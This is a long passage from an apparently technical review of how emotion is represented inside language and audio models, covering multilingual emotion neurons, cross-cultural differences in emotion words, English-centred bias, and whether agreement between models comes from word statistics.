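Speech is useful here because tone, timing and loudness convey emotion separately from the words. In some collections of acted speech, including the German one, the actors say the same sentences in every emotion, so a model can't identify the emotion from the words. But speech has its own surface cues. If angry people are louder in most languages, a neuron that responds to loudness could be mistaken for a multilingual anger neuron.

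The team searched for neurons in eight languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing. They used up to about 50 correctly recognised clips per emotion in each language and recorded how often each neuron was active. A neuron's score is the difference between how often it is active for its top emotion and how often it is active for the runner-up.

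To find multilingual neurons, the team put the scores for each language on a common scale and calculated

multilingual score = average over languages − 0.3 × standard deviation over languages

A neuron that scores 2 in each of four languages gets a combined score of 2, while one that scores 5 in one language and 1 in the other three gets only 1.5, even though its average is also 2. The top 0.5 percent of neurons for each emotion qualify as multilingual. The team fixed this share in advance, so it doesn't measure how common multilingual neurons are.

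A better measure of sharing is how much of a neuron's response to emotion is the same in every language. Zhao and colleagues split the frequency with which a neuron is active into four parts:

frequency = baseline + effect of the language + effect of the emotion + effect of that emotion in that language

The shared fraction is the variance of the third part divided by the combined variance of the third and fourth parts. It ranges from .30 to .59 among the neurons that are most selective when all the languages are pooled. Choosing neurons this way favours those whose response is shared between languages, so the fraction could well be lower for other neurons.

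The language-specific part isn't all due to language, however. Each language's data comes from a single collection, and some collections contain acted speech while others contain natural conversation. The team found that the type of speech mattered at least as much as how closely the languages were related. In their earlier study, *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), emotion neurons also transferred only partly between datasets.

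### What happened when the neurons changed

The team set neurons' activity to zero, and in a separate test multiplied it by 1.5. They measured how much accuracy changed for the matching emotion, beyond the change from doing the same to other emotions' neurons. The effects below are in percentage points for the four languages kept for testing, and each pair gives the multilingual neurons first and then the best set found in any single language.

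| Model | Shared fraction | Switched off | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | .43 | −9.9 / −5.6 | +4.0 / +2.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | .52 | −19.3 / −15.0 | +6.3 / +5.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | .59 | −9.5 / −9.5 | +6.5 / +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | .30 | −7.9 / −6.8 | +3.6 / +4.0 |

Neurons found in eight languages affect emotion recognition in four others, which is stronger evidence of sharing than the overlap in Wu and colleagues' feature counts. The results for MiniCPM and Qwen are less reliable because neither model recognises emotion well. Their average accuracy is about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and MiniCPM answers "neutral" to nearly everything.

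Neurons found in a single language also transfer well to other languages. The best single-language set for Kimi-Audio comes from Urdu, and switching it off lowers the score by 15 points in languages not used in the search. Yet the sets found in different languages have little in common. Their Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) is mostly below .10. At .10, about 18 percent of the neurons in one set are also in the other.

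The most likely explanation for the low overlap is that many neurons respond to the same emotion, and a 0.5 percent cutoff selects different ones in each language. Even a similarity of .10 is about 40 times what two random sets of this size would have. Low overlap between short lists is therefore weak evidence that a model processes emotion separately in each language.

Requiring more consistency across languages didn't help either. Ranking neurons by their weakest language shrank the effect of switching them off in Kimi-Audio from −19.3 to −7.7. Raising the penalty in the formula from 0.3 to 3 made the selected neurons little better than random ones in all four models. The most influential neurons are strong on average across languages, but not necessarily equally strong in each.

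*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) likewise found that text-only models have some neurons that encode emotion across languages and others that specialise in one language. Zhao and colleagues tested only speech, so it is unknown whether the neurons they found also respond to emotion in text.

### Common machinery and equal meaning

If a shared component affects a model's behaviour in both languages, the model uses it to process both, but the two languages' emotion words may still have different meanings in the model. Two words can share features for unpleasantness and social situations but differ in the features that give each word its particular meaning. At layer 9 of Gemma, most features in a typical emotion's English set are absent from its Chinese set.

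Wu and colleagues use the Chinese word 厌烦 for disgust, though it is closer to being fed up with something, and 陷阱 for entrapment, though it usually means a trap or pitfall. The words in each pair could easily share features and still differ in meaning, so counting shared features can't show whether they mean the same thing.

Features that don't overlap between languages may still have the same meaning. A large autoencoder may have one feature for English words about grief and another for Chinese ones, while the language model's later layers process both in the same way. To test this, researchers could replace the English feature with the Chinese one while the model processes an English story, and check whether its predictions about a character change.

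Even if the predictions stayed the same, it would be unclear which language's meaning the two features share. Representations in the middle layers are often closest to English, so a Chinese emotion word could activate the same features as its usual English translation because the model treats the two words as equivalent, even where Chinese speakers would not.

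## Where emotion words differ between cultures and models follow English

Treating a Chinese emotion word as equivalent to its English translation is a mistake only if speakers of the two languages understand the words differently. Comparisons of languages suggest that emotion words and their translations often differ in meaning, although the broadest distinctions between emotions are very widely shared.

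### When one word covers two emotions

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages using colexification, which is when a language uses one word for two related concepts. For example, the Spanish verb *esperar* means both to hope and to wait. If many languages in a family use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably regard those emotions as similar.

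Linking emotions that share a word gives a network for each language family. Suppose languages in one family often have a single word for grief and regret, while those in another often have one for grief and anxiety. Grief is unpleasant in both families, but it is closest to regret in the first network and to anxiety in the second.

The networks varied significantly between language families, and families that are geographically close had more similar ones. Yet every family distinguished emotions mainly by valence and arousal. *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019) concludes that both cultural and biological evolution shaped what emotion words mean. The geographic pattern fits cultural contact, but vocabulary alone can't show that the shared reliance on valence and arousal is biological, because people everywhere may have practical reasons to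 distinguish pleasant states from unpleasant ones.

A multilingual model that represents emotion words accurately should therefore have valence and arousal among its main axes in every language, but the finer relations between the words should differ, particularly between distant language families. A model with identical similarities between emotion words in English, Persian and Thai would misrepresent at least one of those languages.

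*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compared a model with data on colexification, where one word covers two concepts, but it studied everyday concepts and not emotions. In the translation model NLLB-200, pairs of concepts that share a word in at least three language families, such as drink and eat, had an average cosine of .37, compared with .29 for pairs that never share a word. Part of this gap may arise because the model gives both concepts the same vector in languages that use one word for them. The comparison also pools all the language families, so it tests the structure they share and not how they differ.

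### Emotion words in multilingual RoBERTa

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested whether multilingual models preserve differences between languages in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. The models are now old, and the main one, XLM-RoBERTa, turns text into vectors but isn't designed to write replies. The study is still useful because it compares a multilingual model with separate models for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

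The team machine-translated 271 English emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged a model's vectors for two short sentences, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful". To compare two models on joy, they measured the distance from joy to every other emotion in each model and correlated the two lists. In their illustration with four other emotions, the distances are 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in one model and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in the other, which gives a correlation of .83. The final score is the average correlation over all 271 emotions.

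| Language | Own model vs multilingual model | Agreement with English, separate models | Agreement with English, multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | .76 | – | – |
| Spanish | .32 | .22 | .63 |
| Chinese | .38 | .21 | .44 |
| Japanese | .33 | .06 | .49 |

The separate English and Japanese models hardly agreed, but within the multilingual model the agreement between the two languages was .49. English kept most of the arrangement it had in its own model, while the other three languages changed far more. This asymmetry is the main evidence that the other languages moved towards English, rather than all four moving towards each other.

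Havaldar and colleagues attribute the shift to training text such as Wikipedia, which covers the same topics in several languages. They also tested a variant trained to give a translated sentence the same vector as the English original. English again changed least, with agreement of .48 between the two versions, compared with .10 to .33 for the other languages.

But the separate models are a doubtful standard. If every language family distinguishes emotions mainly by valence and arousal, good models of English and Japanese should agree much better than .06. Some of the separate models may just have poor emotion vectors, perhaps because of anisotropy. A weak Japanese model would agree little with either the English model or the multilingual one. Better training would then seem to make Japanese more like English, even if it had only captured structure that English and Japanese speakers share.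 The team would have needed to compare the models with Japanese speakers to tell these possibilities apart.

Repeating the calculation with cosine distances changed the agreement between separate models to −.22 for Spanish and Chinese and −.05 for Japanese, almost the same size as before but with the opposite sign. Negative values would mean that emotions close together in English tend to be far apart in Spanish, so a sign error seems more likely. The multilingual scores hardly changed, so agreement with English rises from separate to multilingual models whether or not the signs are wrong.

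The list of emotions is also biased towards English, because it could only include emotions that have an English name. Its 271 English words became 247 different words or phrases in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and only 210 in Chinese, so some English distinctions were lost.

### Pride and shame

Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. Havaldar and colleagues therefore expected English pride to be more pleasant and higher in arousal than Japanese pride, and English shame to be more unpleasant than Japanese shame. They placed the English and Japanese versions of "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on valence and arousal axes made from words in both languages.

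Pride was slightly more pleasant and shame slightly more unpleasant in English than in Japanese, but English pride was not higher in arousal. The team considers the result inconclusive. A simpler possible explanation for the two valence differences is that Japanese sentences are less spread out along the valence axis in general, which would put both pride and shame closer to the middle.

They then measured how likely GPT-3 was to continue descriptions of six situations, such as winning an award in front of colleagues, with different feelings, and found no consistent cultural pattern. Comparing a sentence's probability between languages is unreliable because its translation may have a different number of tokens. Comparing two feelings within each language is somewhat better. On the published figures, GPT-3 favoured "proud" over "embarrassed" by a larger margin in Japanese than in English in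 all six situations, the opposite of what the psychology predicts. This result could also be an artefact if the Japanese word for "embarrassed" takes more tokens.

The last test used 19 questions about situations in which cultures differ, such as guests who keep their shoes on indoors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question in two versions, one in English with a sentence such as "You live in Japan" and one in the local language with no country named. When the question was about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4's answer to the English prompt described feeling nervous, while its answer to the Japanese prompt described the confrontation as fun and exciting.

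Two fluent speakers of each language rated the answers. For Chinese and Japanese, they found the answers less appropriate when the prompt was in that language than when it was in English. But only the English prompts included where the speaker lived. The raters also gave a single score for wording and cultural fit, so awkward Japanese would lower the score even if the emotion was culturally appropriate.

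### Native speakers' judgements of newer models

More recent studies use more human data and still find that models often do better in English. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) translated 1,166 short English scenarios into six other languages. At least five native speakers of each of the seven languages chose from 14 emotions for every scenario, so the same scenario can have different correct answers in Arabic and Spanish. Of the 17 models they tested, 15 did best in English.

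Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the original emotion-vector study, had the highest English score, 62 percent, but scored 30 percent in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 47 percent. Prompting in the local language didn't reliably help. On a separate set of scenarios with pictures, Gemma 3 27B matched Japanese speakers' answers 30 percent of the time with Japanese prompts, 44 percent with English prompts and 39 percent with Arabic prompts.

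Some of the English advantage may come from how Dai and colleagues built their test. GPT-4.5 wrote the scenarios in English and then translated them, so the English versions may be more natural. The researchers also kept only scenarios where three language models had predicted different emotions in different languages, so the test leaves out cultural differences that none of those models predicted.

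*ArtECulture* (2026) uses emotional responses to art to separate the language of the prompt from the culture the model is asked about. Accuracy was always highest for the English-speaking culture, whatever the language of the prompt, so the prompt's language can't explain the whole gap in accuracy between cultures.

However, the models' default pattern isn't necessarily that of English-speaking people. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, compared six models with an earlier study of 598 European and Latin Americans. That study distinguished engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which connect people, from disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert independence. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly, and European Americans expressed disengaging ones more strongly. (One table in the newer paper swaps anger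 and guilt, but its text uses the usual grouping.)

All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for both groups, so they were wrong about European Americans, who are probably better represented in their training data. The models' ratings correlated at .72 with one another on average, but at only .47 with people's. Agreement between models is poor evidence that they agree with people, including people in the United States.

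Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models may favour engaging emotions because their developers train them to be agreeable. If so, some of what looks like an English pattern comes from this training, and testing base models would help separate the two influences. English still had an advantage in this study, since switching from Spanish to English prompts improved the overall match with Mexican and Chilean participants in all six models.

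Models still do worse outside English, and prompting them in the local language can still make them worse. The main change since 2023 is that imitation of English speakers no longer seems enough to explain these problems. The two most detailed studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Words without a translation

These newer studies measure models' answers, which may not reflect how the models represent emotion internally. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) looked at activations in models trained on Korean and English to see whether emotion words with no single-word translation, such as "lovesick", have weaker matches in the other language than words that have one.

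They put each adjective in the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and found the closest emotion word in the other language. They compared 19 Korean words and 27 English words that had no translation with more than 200 translated words in each language. They repeated the comparison in 4,000 versions of the vector space for each language. The untranslatable words had weaker matches in 94 percent of the versions for Korean and 97 percent for English. The versions amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent tests, because they are all variations on ten combinations of model and layer.

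A classifier that combined the results scored a randomly chosen untranslatable word above a randomly chosen translated one 81 percent of the time for Korean and 76 percent for English, compared with 50 percent by chance. So, at least in these models, training on both languages hasn't made the representation of every Korean emotion word match that of an English one.

This doesn't show that the models understand the untranslatable words as Korean speakers do. Such words may be rarer, and a model's vectors for rare words are likely to be noisier, which would also weaken their matches. Comparing words of equal frequency would control for this. Jung and colleagues also used only adjectives in one short sentence, so the study is weak evidence about how the models process Korean stories about these emotions.

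### Why agreement between languages is ambiguous

High agreement between languages has two possible explanations. Speakers of different languages may arrange emotions similarly, and the model may have learned this from each language separately. Or the model may have learned one arrangement, mostly from English, and applied it to the other languages.

The evidence for shared directions and shared features in the last two sections fits both explanations. Xue and colleagues found that their vectors for the task of labelling emotions point in very similar directions whether the examples are in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, which also fits both. *Emo-H2A* (2026) built axes for valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) in two small models. Emotion words with similar meanings in five languages fell close together on these axes, whether they were built from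 English or Chinese words. But a model that treated every Chinese word as its English translation would give the same result.

Low agreement between languages is also ambiguous. Radwan and colleagues translated their nine emotion stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and made a valence axis from each translation. In Qwen3-4B, which they describe as English-centred, these axes did no better than chance. In mT0-base, a small multilingual model, the translated stories worked better than the English ones. Cultural differences are unlikely to explain the failure in Qwen, because the stories were translations of the same text. The model or the fragile method is a more likely cause.

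### A test that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could compare a model's arrangement of emotions in each language with ratings from that language's own speakers. A high correlation wouldn't be enough, though, as these invented valence ratings from −3 to 3 show:

| Emotion | English speakers | Japanese speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| pride | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
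| calm | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| shame | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| anger | −2.3 | −2.4 | −0.1 |

The English and Japanese ratings correlate at .94. If a model gave every Japanese word its English rating, its ratings would also correlate at .94 with those of Japanese speakers, and it would seem to understand them very well.

The test has to concentrate on where the groups disagree. For each emotion, researchers would calculate

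model difference = model's value in Japanese − model's value in English

human difference = Japanese speakers' rating − English speakers' rating

and check whether the first tracks the second. In a model that copied English, the model difference would be zero for every emotion. In a faithful model, pride would be less pleasant in Japanese than in English and shame less unpleasant.

Researchers would have to use the same axis to measure the model's values in both languages, because fitting a separate axis to each group's ratings could introduce the differences they were looking for. The human differences also have to be reliable. If the differences found with half of the raters don't predict those found with the other half, even an accurate model would fail the test.

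The closest evidence from activations comes from Wu and colleagues' *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, in which predictors of human word ratings worked less well across languages than within one. They suggest that this may reflect both universal and language-specific aspects of emotion. But each predictor learned from human ratings, so it could pick up a Chinese pattern of valence even if the model's features followed English. A decisive test would use words that Chinese and English speakers rate differently, and check whose ratings the model's Chinese representations match better.

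Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, did something close to the human side of this test. They used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector and come from a much simpler method than a language model. For English, Polish and French, they found the direction that best predicted native speakers' ratings. They then compared the directions between languages. These are the 95 percent intervals for the cosines:

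| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | .87–.89 | .79–.82 | .64–.72 |
| English and French | .69–.80 | .64–.73 | – |
| Polish and French | .64–.75 | .65–.74 | – |

The word vectors for each language were trained separately and aligned only by a rotation, so English training data couldn't change the structure of the Polish vectors as it might in a shared network. The directions agree far better than chance but aren't identical.

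Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared and that arousal and dominance differ more. This pattern is clear between English and Polish, but Polish and French agree about equally well on valence and arousal. The lower figures for French may partly reflect noise, since its list has only 993 usable words, compared with 13,541 for English. The lists also contain different kinds of words. Compared with each other, the English arousal direction leaned towards sexual anatomy and the French one towards family and longing. The team warns that such contrasts can come from the word lists or the training text rather than culture.

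Nobody seems to have run the full test on a language model's activations. A first step would be to repeat the word-vector comparison inside a multilingual model. If the cosine between its English and Polish valence directions were well above .89, English might be influencing Polish, although less noisy vectors could also raise it.

A full test would need emotion words chosen separately in each language, with texts and ratings from native speakers of each. To compare finer relations than valence, researchers could supplement the ratings with the networks that Jackson and colleagues built. The texts would have to convey each emotion without naming it, as the stories for Claude were meant to. Otherwise, two emotions that share a word would be close together in the model just because of that word.

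## How much of the agreement comes from word statistics

Stories about grief contain different words from stories about joy, even when they never name the emotion. Any method that tracks words will therefore separate the two, and two models that read the same stories will tend to separate them in the same way. This could explain much of the agreement between language models, even if they have nothing deeper in common.

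### The argument at its strongest

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, most of it written by people. Pleasantness is one of the main dimensions along which people judge what words mean, a finding that Hollowell traces to research from the 1950s. A model that predicts this text well would almost certainly learn the same dimension.

It applies even more strongly to testing, because most studies give every model the same passages. Suppose that the stories about three emotions differ only in how often they use three words:

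| Emotion | laughed | cried | trembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| cheerful | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| afraid | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If a model gives each word a random vector of the same length, with thousands of coordinates, the vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the model represents the three words as unrelated. If each emotion's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the cosine between joyful and cheerful is (3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / 10, or .9. The cosine is .3 for cheerful and afraid and .1 for joyful and afraid.

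A second model with different random vectors would produce the same three cosines, so the two similarity tables would match. A rotation would also map one model's emotion vectors onto the other's, even though neither model has learned anything about emotions or even words.

### Emotion vectors with no layers run

Hollowell measured how much of the emotion geometry in the six Gemma 2 models exists before any layer runs. He averaged the embedding-table vectors of each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, then made and cleaned the emotion vectors in the usual way. These averages ignore word order and context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same average.

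In all six models, PC1 of these vectors correlates moderately with human valence ratings (.48 to .51). PC2 correlates only weakly with arousal ratings (.12 to .18), and the correlation is not significantly different from zero in any model. The same contrast appears with two other sets of human ratings.

In the 27B base model, the embedding table also accounts for much of the finer arrangement. Hollowell's earlier replication found a cosine of .88 between the similarity tables from the embeddings and from layer 31, about two thirds of the way through the model. Squaring the cosine shows that a rescaled copy of the first table would account for roughly 78 percent of the second. In the embeddings, "afraid" and "scared" already have a cosine of .96. The ten emotion clusters from the embeddings match those at layer 31 with a score of .48, compared with an average of .69 between repeated runs at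 layer 31.

The embedding table is applied before any layer runs, but training adjusts the table and the layers together, so the table may represent valence partly because the layers use that information. This makes it a less pure measure of word statistics than word counts would be.

### Why cleaning matters

The valence result also depends on cleaning. For the embedding-table vectors, this meant removing the three directions along which the embeddings of neutral dialogues vary most. Hollowell suspects that these directions reflect word frequency, length and formatting, but didn't check. These are the correlations with human ratings in the base models:

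| Model | Valence, raw embeddings | Valence, cleaned embeddings | Valence, two thirds depth | Arousal, raw embeddings | Arousal, cleaned embeddings | Arousal, two thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | .030 | .485 | .711 | .195 | .125 | .499 |
| 9B | .063 | .507 | .715 | .315 | .150 | .577 |
| 27B | .378 | .479 | .720 | .282 | .179 | .668 |

The tuned models' embeddings give nearly the same values. Without cleaning, the correlation with valence in the 2B and 9B models is close to zero and smaller than the correlation with arousal. Someone who skipped this step would conclude that the smaller models' embedding tables hold more information about arousal than about valence.

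The raw embeddings may still contain valence on a lower component, as Apertus's early layers may. Similarly, the cleaned embeddings may contain arousal on a lower component.

The conclusion of Hollowell's replication, that the network has to build arousal itself, seems too strong. Valence appeared among the leading components and arousal didn't, but the replication cites earlier research that recovered human ratings of affect from static word vectors. Predicting the arousal of held-out emotions from all the embedding coordinates would be a fairer test.

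### Mapping one embedding table onto another

Hollowell also repeated the held-out mapping test on the cleaned embedding-table vectors, fitting maps between every pair of the six models in both directions. The correct emotion ranked first in every held-out case. The typical cosine between a predicted vector and the correct one was .94 to .96, compared with .97 to .98 at two-thirds depth.

So the deeper maps can succeed even if the models' layers do nothing similar. They may not even need similar embeddings, since the random vectors in the earlier example would also match after a rotation. Running the same test with random embedding tables would show how much of the result comes from the shared stories. Google's real tables are probably somewhat alike, because all six models share a tokenizer and pretraining data.

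### Counting words across different topics

Giving two models the same stories also gives them the same details, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence. When Hollowell removed this overlap by giving the models separate sets of topics, the correct emotion still ranked first in 87 to 92 percent of cases.

The word count that did equally well uses no language model. For each set of topics, it builds a profile of how often each word appears in an emotion's stories. It then takes an emotion's profile from one set and picks the most similar profile from the other. It picked the correct emotion 87.7 percent of the time in one direction and 88.3 percent in the other, compared with 0.6 percent for guessing. Removing the single-word names of the emotions from the counts made no difference.

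The split rules out shared topics as the explanation for the match, and the second check rules out the emotion names. The match could still come from wording typical of each emotion, such as clenched fists for anger or slumped shoulders for sadness.

The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the word-count method. Words such as "clenched" are the same in both sets of stories, so the profiles line up automatically, whereas a map between models has to learn how their coordinates correspond from about 137 emotions. The two methods could also reach equal accuracy using different information.

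A more direct approach is to remove what the embeddings explain from both models' similarity tables and see whether the remainders still agree. If A and B are the two models' tables, W is the table made from embeddings alone, and c is the cosine between two of them, then the cosine between the remainders is

(c(A,B) − c(A,W) × c(B,W)) / √((1 − c(A,W)²)(1 − c(B,W)²))

For the 27B base model, c(A,W) is .88. Hollowell compared this model with three other Gemma 2 models and found agreement of at least .99 with each. He doesn't report c(B,W), but given these figures, the result is at least about .96 for any possible value of c(B,W). So the part of the 27B model's arrangement that its embeddings don't explain is also nearly the same in the other three models.

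This is evidence that the models' layers change the arrangement in similar ways. But the evidence comes from one model family, and the layers could be responding to other features of the shared stories, such as common phrases, rather than to what happens in them.

### Valence in older word vectors

Researchers could measure valence in word vectors well before current language models existed. Toney and Caliskan (2021), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, used static word vectors, which reflect the company each word keeps. They scored each word by comparing it with a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones:

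score = (average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all these cosines

In seven sets of English word vectors, the valence scores correlated at .82 to .88 with human ratings. The researchers also applied the method to Chinese, German, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and to vectors made from English texts of each decade from 1800 to 1990. They conclude that valence associations are widely shared across the seven languages and over 200 years. The human ratings also agree closely between languages, with correlations of .83 to .96 on the 143 words that all seven lists contain.

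The English figures are higher than the .48 to .51 for Gemma 2's embeddings, but the task is easier. ValNorm starts from words already known to be pleasant or unpleasant, while PC1 is computed without such labels. ValNorm also scores single words, many of them as clear-cut as "loyalty" and "hatred".

These results support the word-statistics argument, since such a simple method finds valence without interpreting sentences. A shared valence axis is therefore weak evidence that language models have anything more sophisticated in common. But the results also weaken the idea that models agree only because they trained on the same text, since valence appears in vectors built from text in different languages and from nineteenth-century English.

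The agreement more likely arises because people everywhere evaluate many things similarly and write accordingly. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) collected human ratings of 100,000 words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages. Words kept much the same emotional content in translation. Every language also leaned towards positive words, and this bias hardly depended on how common the words were. That makes it less likely that a valence axis actually tracks word frequency.

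### What the layers add

Word statistics leave a good deal unexplained. Hollowell found that PC1's correlation with valence ratings rises by .21 to .29 between the embedding table and two thirds of the way through each Gemma 2 model, and PC2's correlation with arousal ratings rises by .24 to .49. In the 27B base model, PC1 explains 23 percent of the variation in valence ratings at the embedding table and 52 percent at the later layer. PC2 explains 3 percent of the variation in arousal ratings at the embedding table and 45 percent at the later layer.

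It is unclear whether the layers strengthen the valence direction in the embeddings or build a different one that tracks the same ratings. Some of the rise in arousal could also come from arousal moving to PC2 from a lower component.

The word count did just as well without the emotion names, which weakens another common reply, that the stories don't name their emotions. Hollowell read 300 of his stories and found that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used its name or an obvious variant, but such stories can still contain near-synonyms.

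Cases where the wording barely changes are more convincing evidence that emotion representations depend on more than word statistics. In the painkiller test on Claude, for example, the later layers represented more fear when only the dose increased. Word counts aren't enough to tell that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous. This shows that one model uses context to represent emotion, but not that different models do so in the same way.

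There is also evidence that a model's arrangement of words differs from simple word statistics in ways that matter for its behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which two of 16 nouns were most closely related to a given noun. They repeated this until every pair of the 5,000 nouns had appeared together, then built a similarity table from each model's choices.

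A model's choices helped to predict how similar two words were in its activations, even for words not used to fit the prediction. They improved on predictions from static word vectors, the older language model BERT and the average of the other seven models. So a model's answers reflect some structure in its activations that neither word vectors nor the average of the other models captures. The words were ordinary nouns, so the result may not extend to the finer relations between emotions.

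### Where a representation comes from and what it does

Even if the arrangement comes entirely from which words occur together, a model can still use it, just as a base model can use the grammar and arithmetic it learned from text. Adding emotion vectors changed Claude's choices, and removing the sentiment direction made Pythia much worse at classifying reviews.

The argument does make agreement between models weaker evidence of a lasting property of the models themselves. If twelve models agree because they all processed the same passages, their agreement is closer to one observation than to twelve. Steering one model doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the vectors have an effect in that model.

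### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A rival explanation is that models agree because they are learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between networks trained on text and networks trained on images, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For emotion, this would mean that any good enough model learns, from whatever data it has, that losses tend to make people sad and insults tend to make them angry.

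The two explanations overlap because text reflects the world it describes. They differ most clearly for models that share no training text, which the Platonic hypothesis still predicts will agree.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured similarity. Some similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated models, and they rise as the models become wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. For models with 26 and 46 layers, that is the best of 1,196 comparisons, and deeper models have more chances of a high score because they have more layers to compare.

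They correct the score by repeatedly shuffling how items in one model are paired with items in the other, recomputing the score each time, and taking a high value from these shuffled scores as the new zero. If the real score is .40 and this threshold is .30, the corrected score is (.40 − .30) / (1 − .30), or .14. When the real score is the best match across all layers, each shuffled score must also be the best match across all layers.

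After correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, including between text and image models, but not on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on which items are near each other. If so, models would place "afraid" close to "scared" but might differ in how far they place "anger" from "sadness".

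Two unrelated models can have a high CKA when a study uses few emotions and the models' vectors have many coordinates. If the vectors spread evenly over d coordinates, the expected CKA on n emotions is roughly d / (n + d). This is .93 for 171 emotions and 2,304 coordinates, and above .99 for six emotions and 4,000 coordinates. Real emotion vectors spread much less evenly, which lowers the figure, but CKA values of .90 or .99 for six emotions still mean little without a comparison to shuffled scores.

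Correlations between similarity tables have less of this problem, because they leave out each emotion's similarity with itself and average about zero when the labels are shuffled. Hollowell's main mapping result also passes a shuffling test, since none of 10,000 shuffled versions matched the real score. But this test only shows whether two models are related at all, and the two models with random word vectors would pass it too.

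Models trained on different languages are a better test. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three versions of BERT, one trained only on English, one on Chinese and one on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences. They then fitted a rotation between two models' representations on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

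Compared with untrained models, the trained ones agreed at an average correlation of .115. Agreement rose from .054 in the first layer to .154 in the later middle layers. English and French generally agreed more closely with each other than either did with Chinese. The models shared no training language or wording, so identical word counts can't explain the agreement, although the three training sets may have covered many of the same subjects.

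The correlations are small and concern whole sentences, whose meaning involves much more than emotion. They support a weak form of convergence but give little evidence about whether separately trained models would arrange guilt, shame and regret in similar ways.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to have two models from different families read separate sets of stories, written by different people about different topics, and then fit a map between the resulting emotion vectors. Swapping writers between Apertus and Gemma 4 was a step in this direction, but both models still read each writer's stories. The maps would also need to do better than a word count on the same stories. If they only matched it, wording alone could still explain the agreement.

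Researchers could also alter the training text. They could train one small model on ordinary documents and another on the same documents with the words of each in random order. Shuffling keeps each document's word counts but removes the information about who did what to whom. If both models arranged emotions in the same way, word counts would be enough to produce the arrangement. Researchers could train a third model on stories rewritten so that, for example, people who win prizes feel ashamed. If the positions of pride and shame changed to match, the arrangement would depend on what the text describes and not just on the network's design.

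An easier version would shuffle the words in the test stories and give them to existing models. If the emotion vectors from the later layers kept their arrangement, context would have little effect on it. A large change would be harder to interpret, because scrambled text is very different from the models' usual input and might disrupt them in other ways.

The most direct test would use situations with no emotion words and identical wording:

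- Ana won the final and Ben lost. Ana walked home.
- Ben won the final and Ana lost. Ana walked home.

The two versions of the story about Ana contain exactly the same words in a different order, so word counts and averaged embeddings can't distinguish them, but Ana probably feels very different in each. To test whether two models represent this difference similarly, researchers could fit a map between the models on ordinary emotion stories. They would then use it to carry over the difference between the first model's representations of the two versions, measured at the end of the last sentence. If the mapped difference matched the second model's own across many such pairs, the models would represent the situations similarly in a way that word counts can't explain.

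Hollowell proposes another test, which needs no new stories. It compares the valence direction in a model's embedding table with the valence direction two thirds of the way through its layers, which is possible because both use the same coordinates. The vectors he released are enough to calculate the cosine between the two directions and how much of the variation among emotions at the later layer lies along the embedding direction. A high cosine would suggest that the layers mostly carry forward what the embeddings contain. To find out whether the later direction depends on the earlier one, researchers would have to change the activations along the embedding direction and see whether valence in the later layers changes too.

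## Shared emotion geometry and differing behaviour

The shared arrangement of emotions doesn't determine which emotions are active at a given moment. Two models could have identical tables of similarities between emotion vectors, yet when a user insults them, one might activate its "calm" vector and the other its "desperate" vector. The tables can't show this difference because they contain only the angles between vectors.

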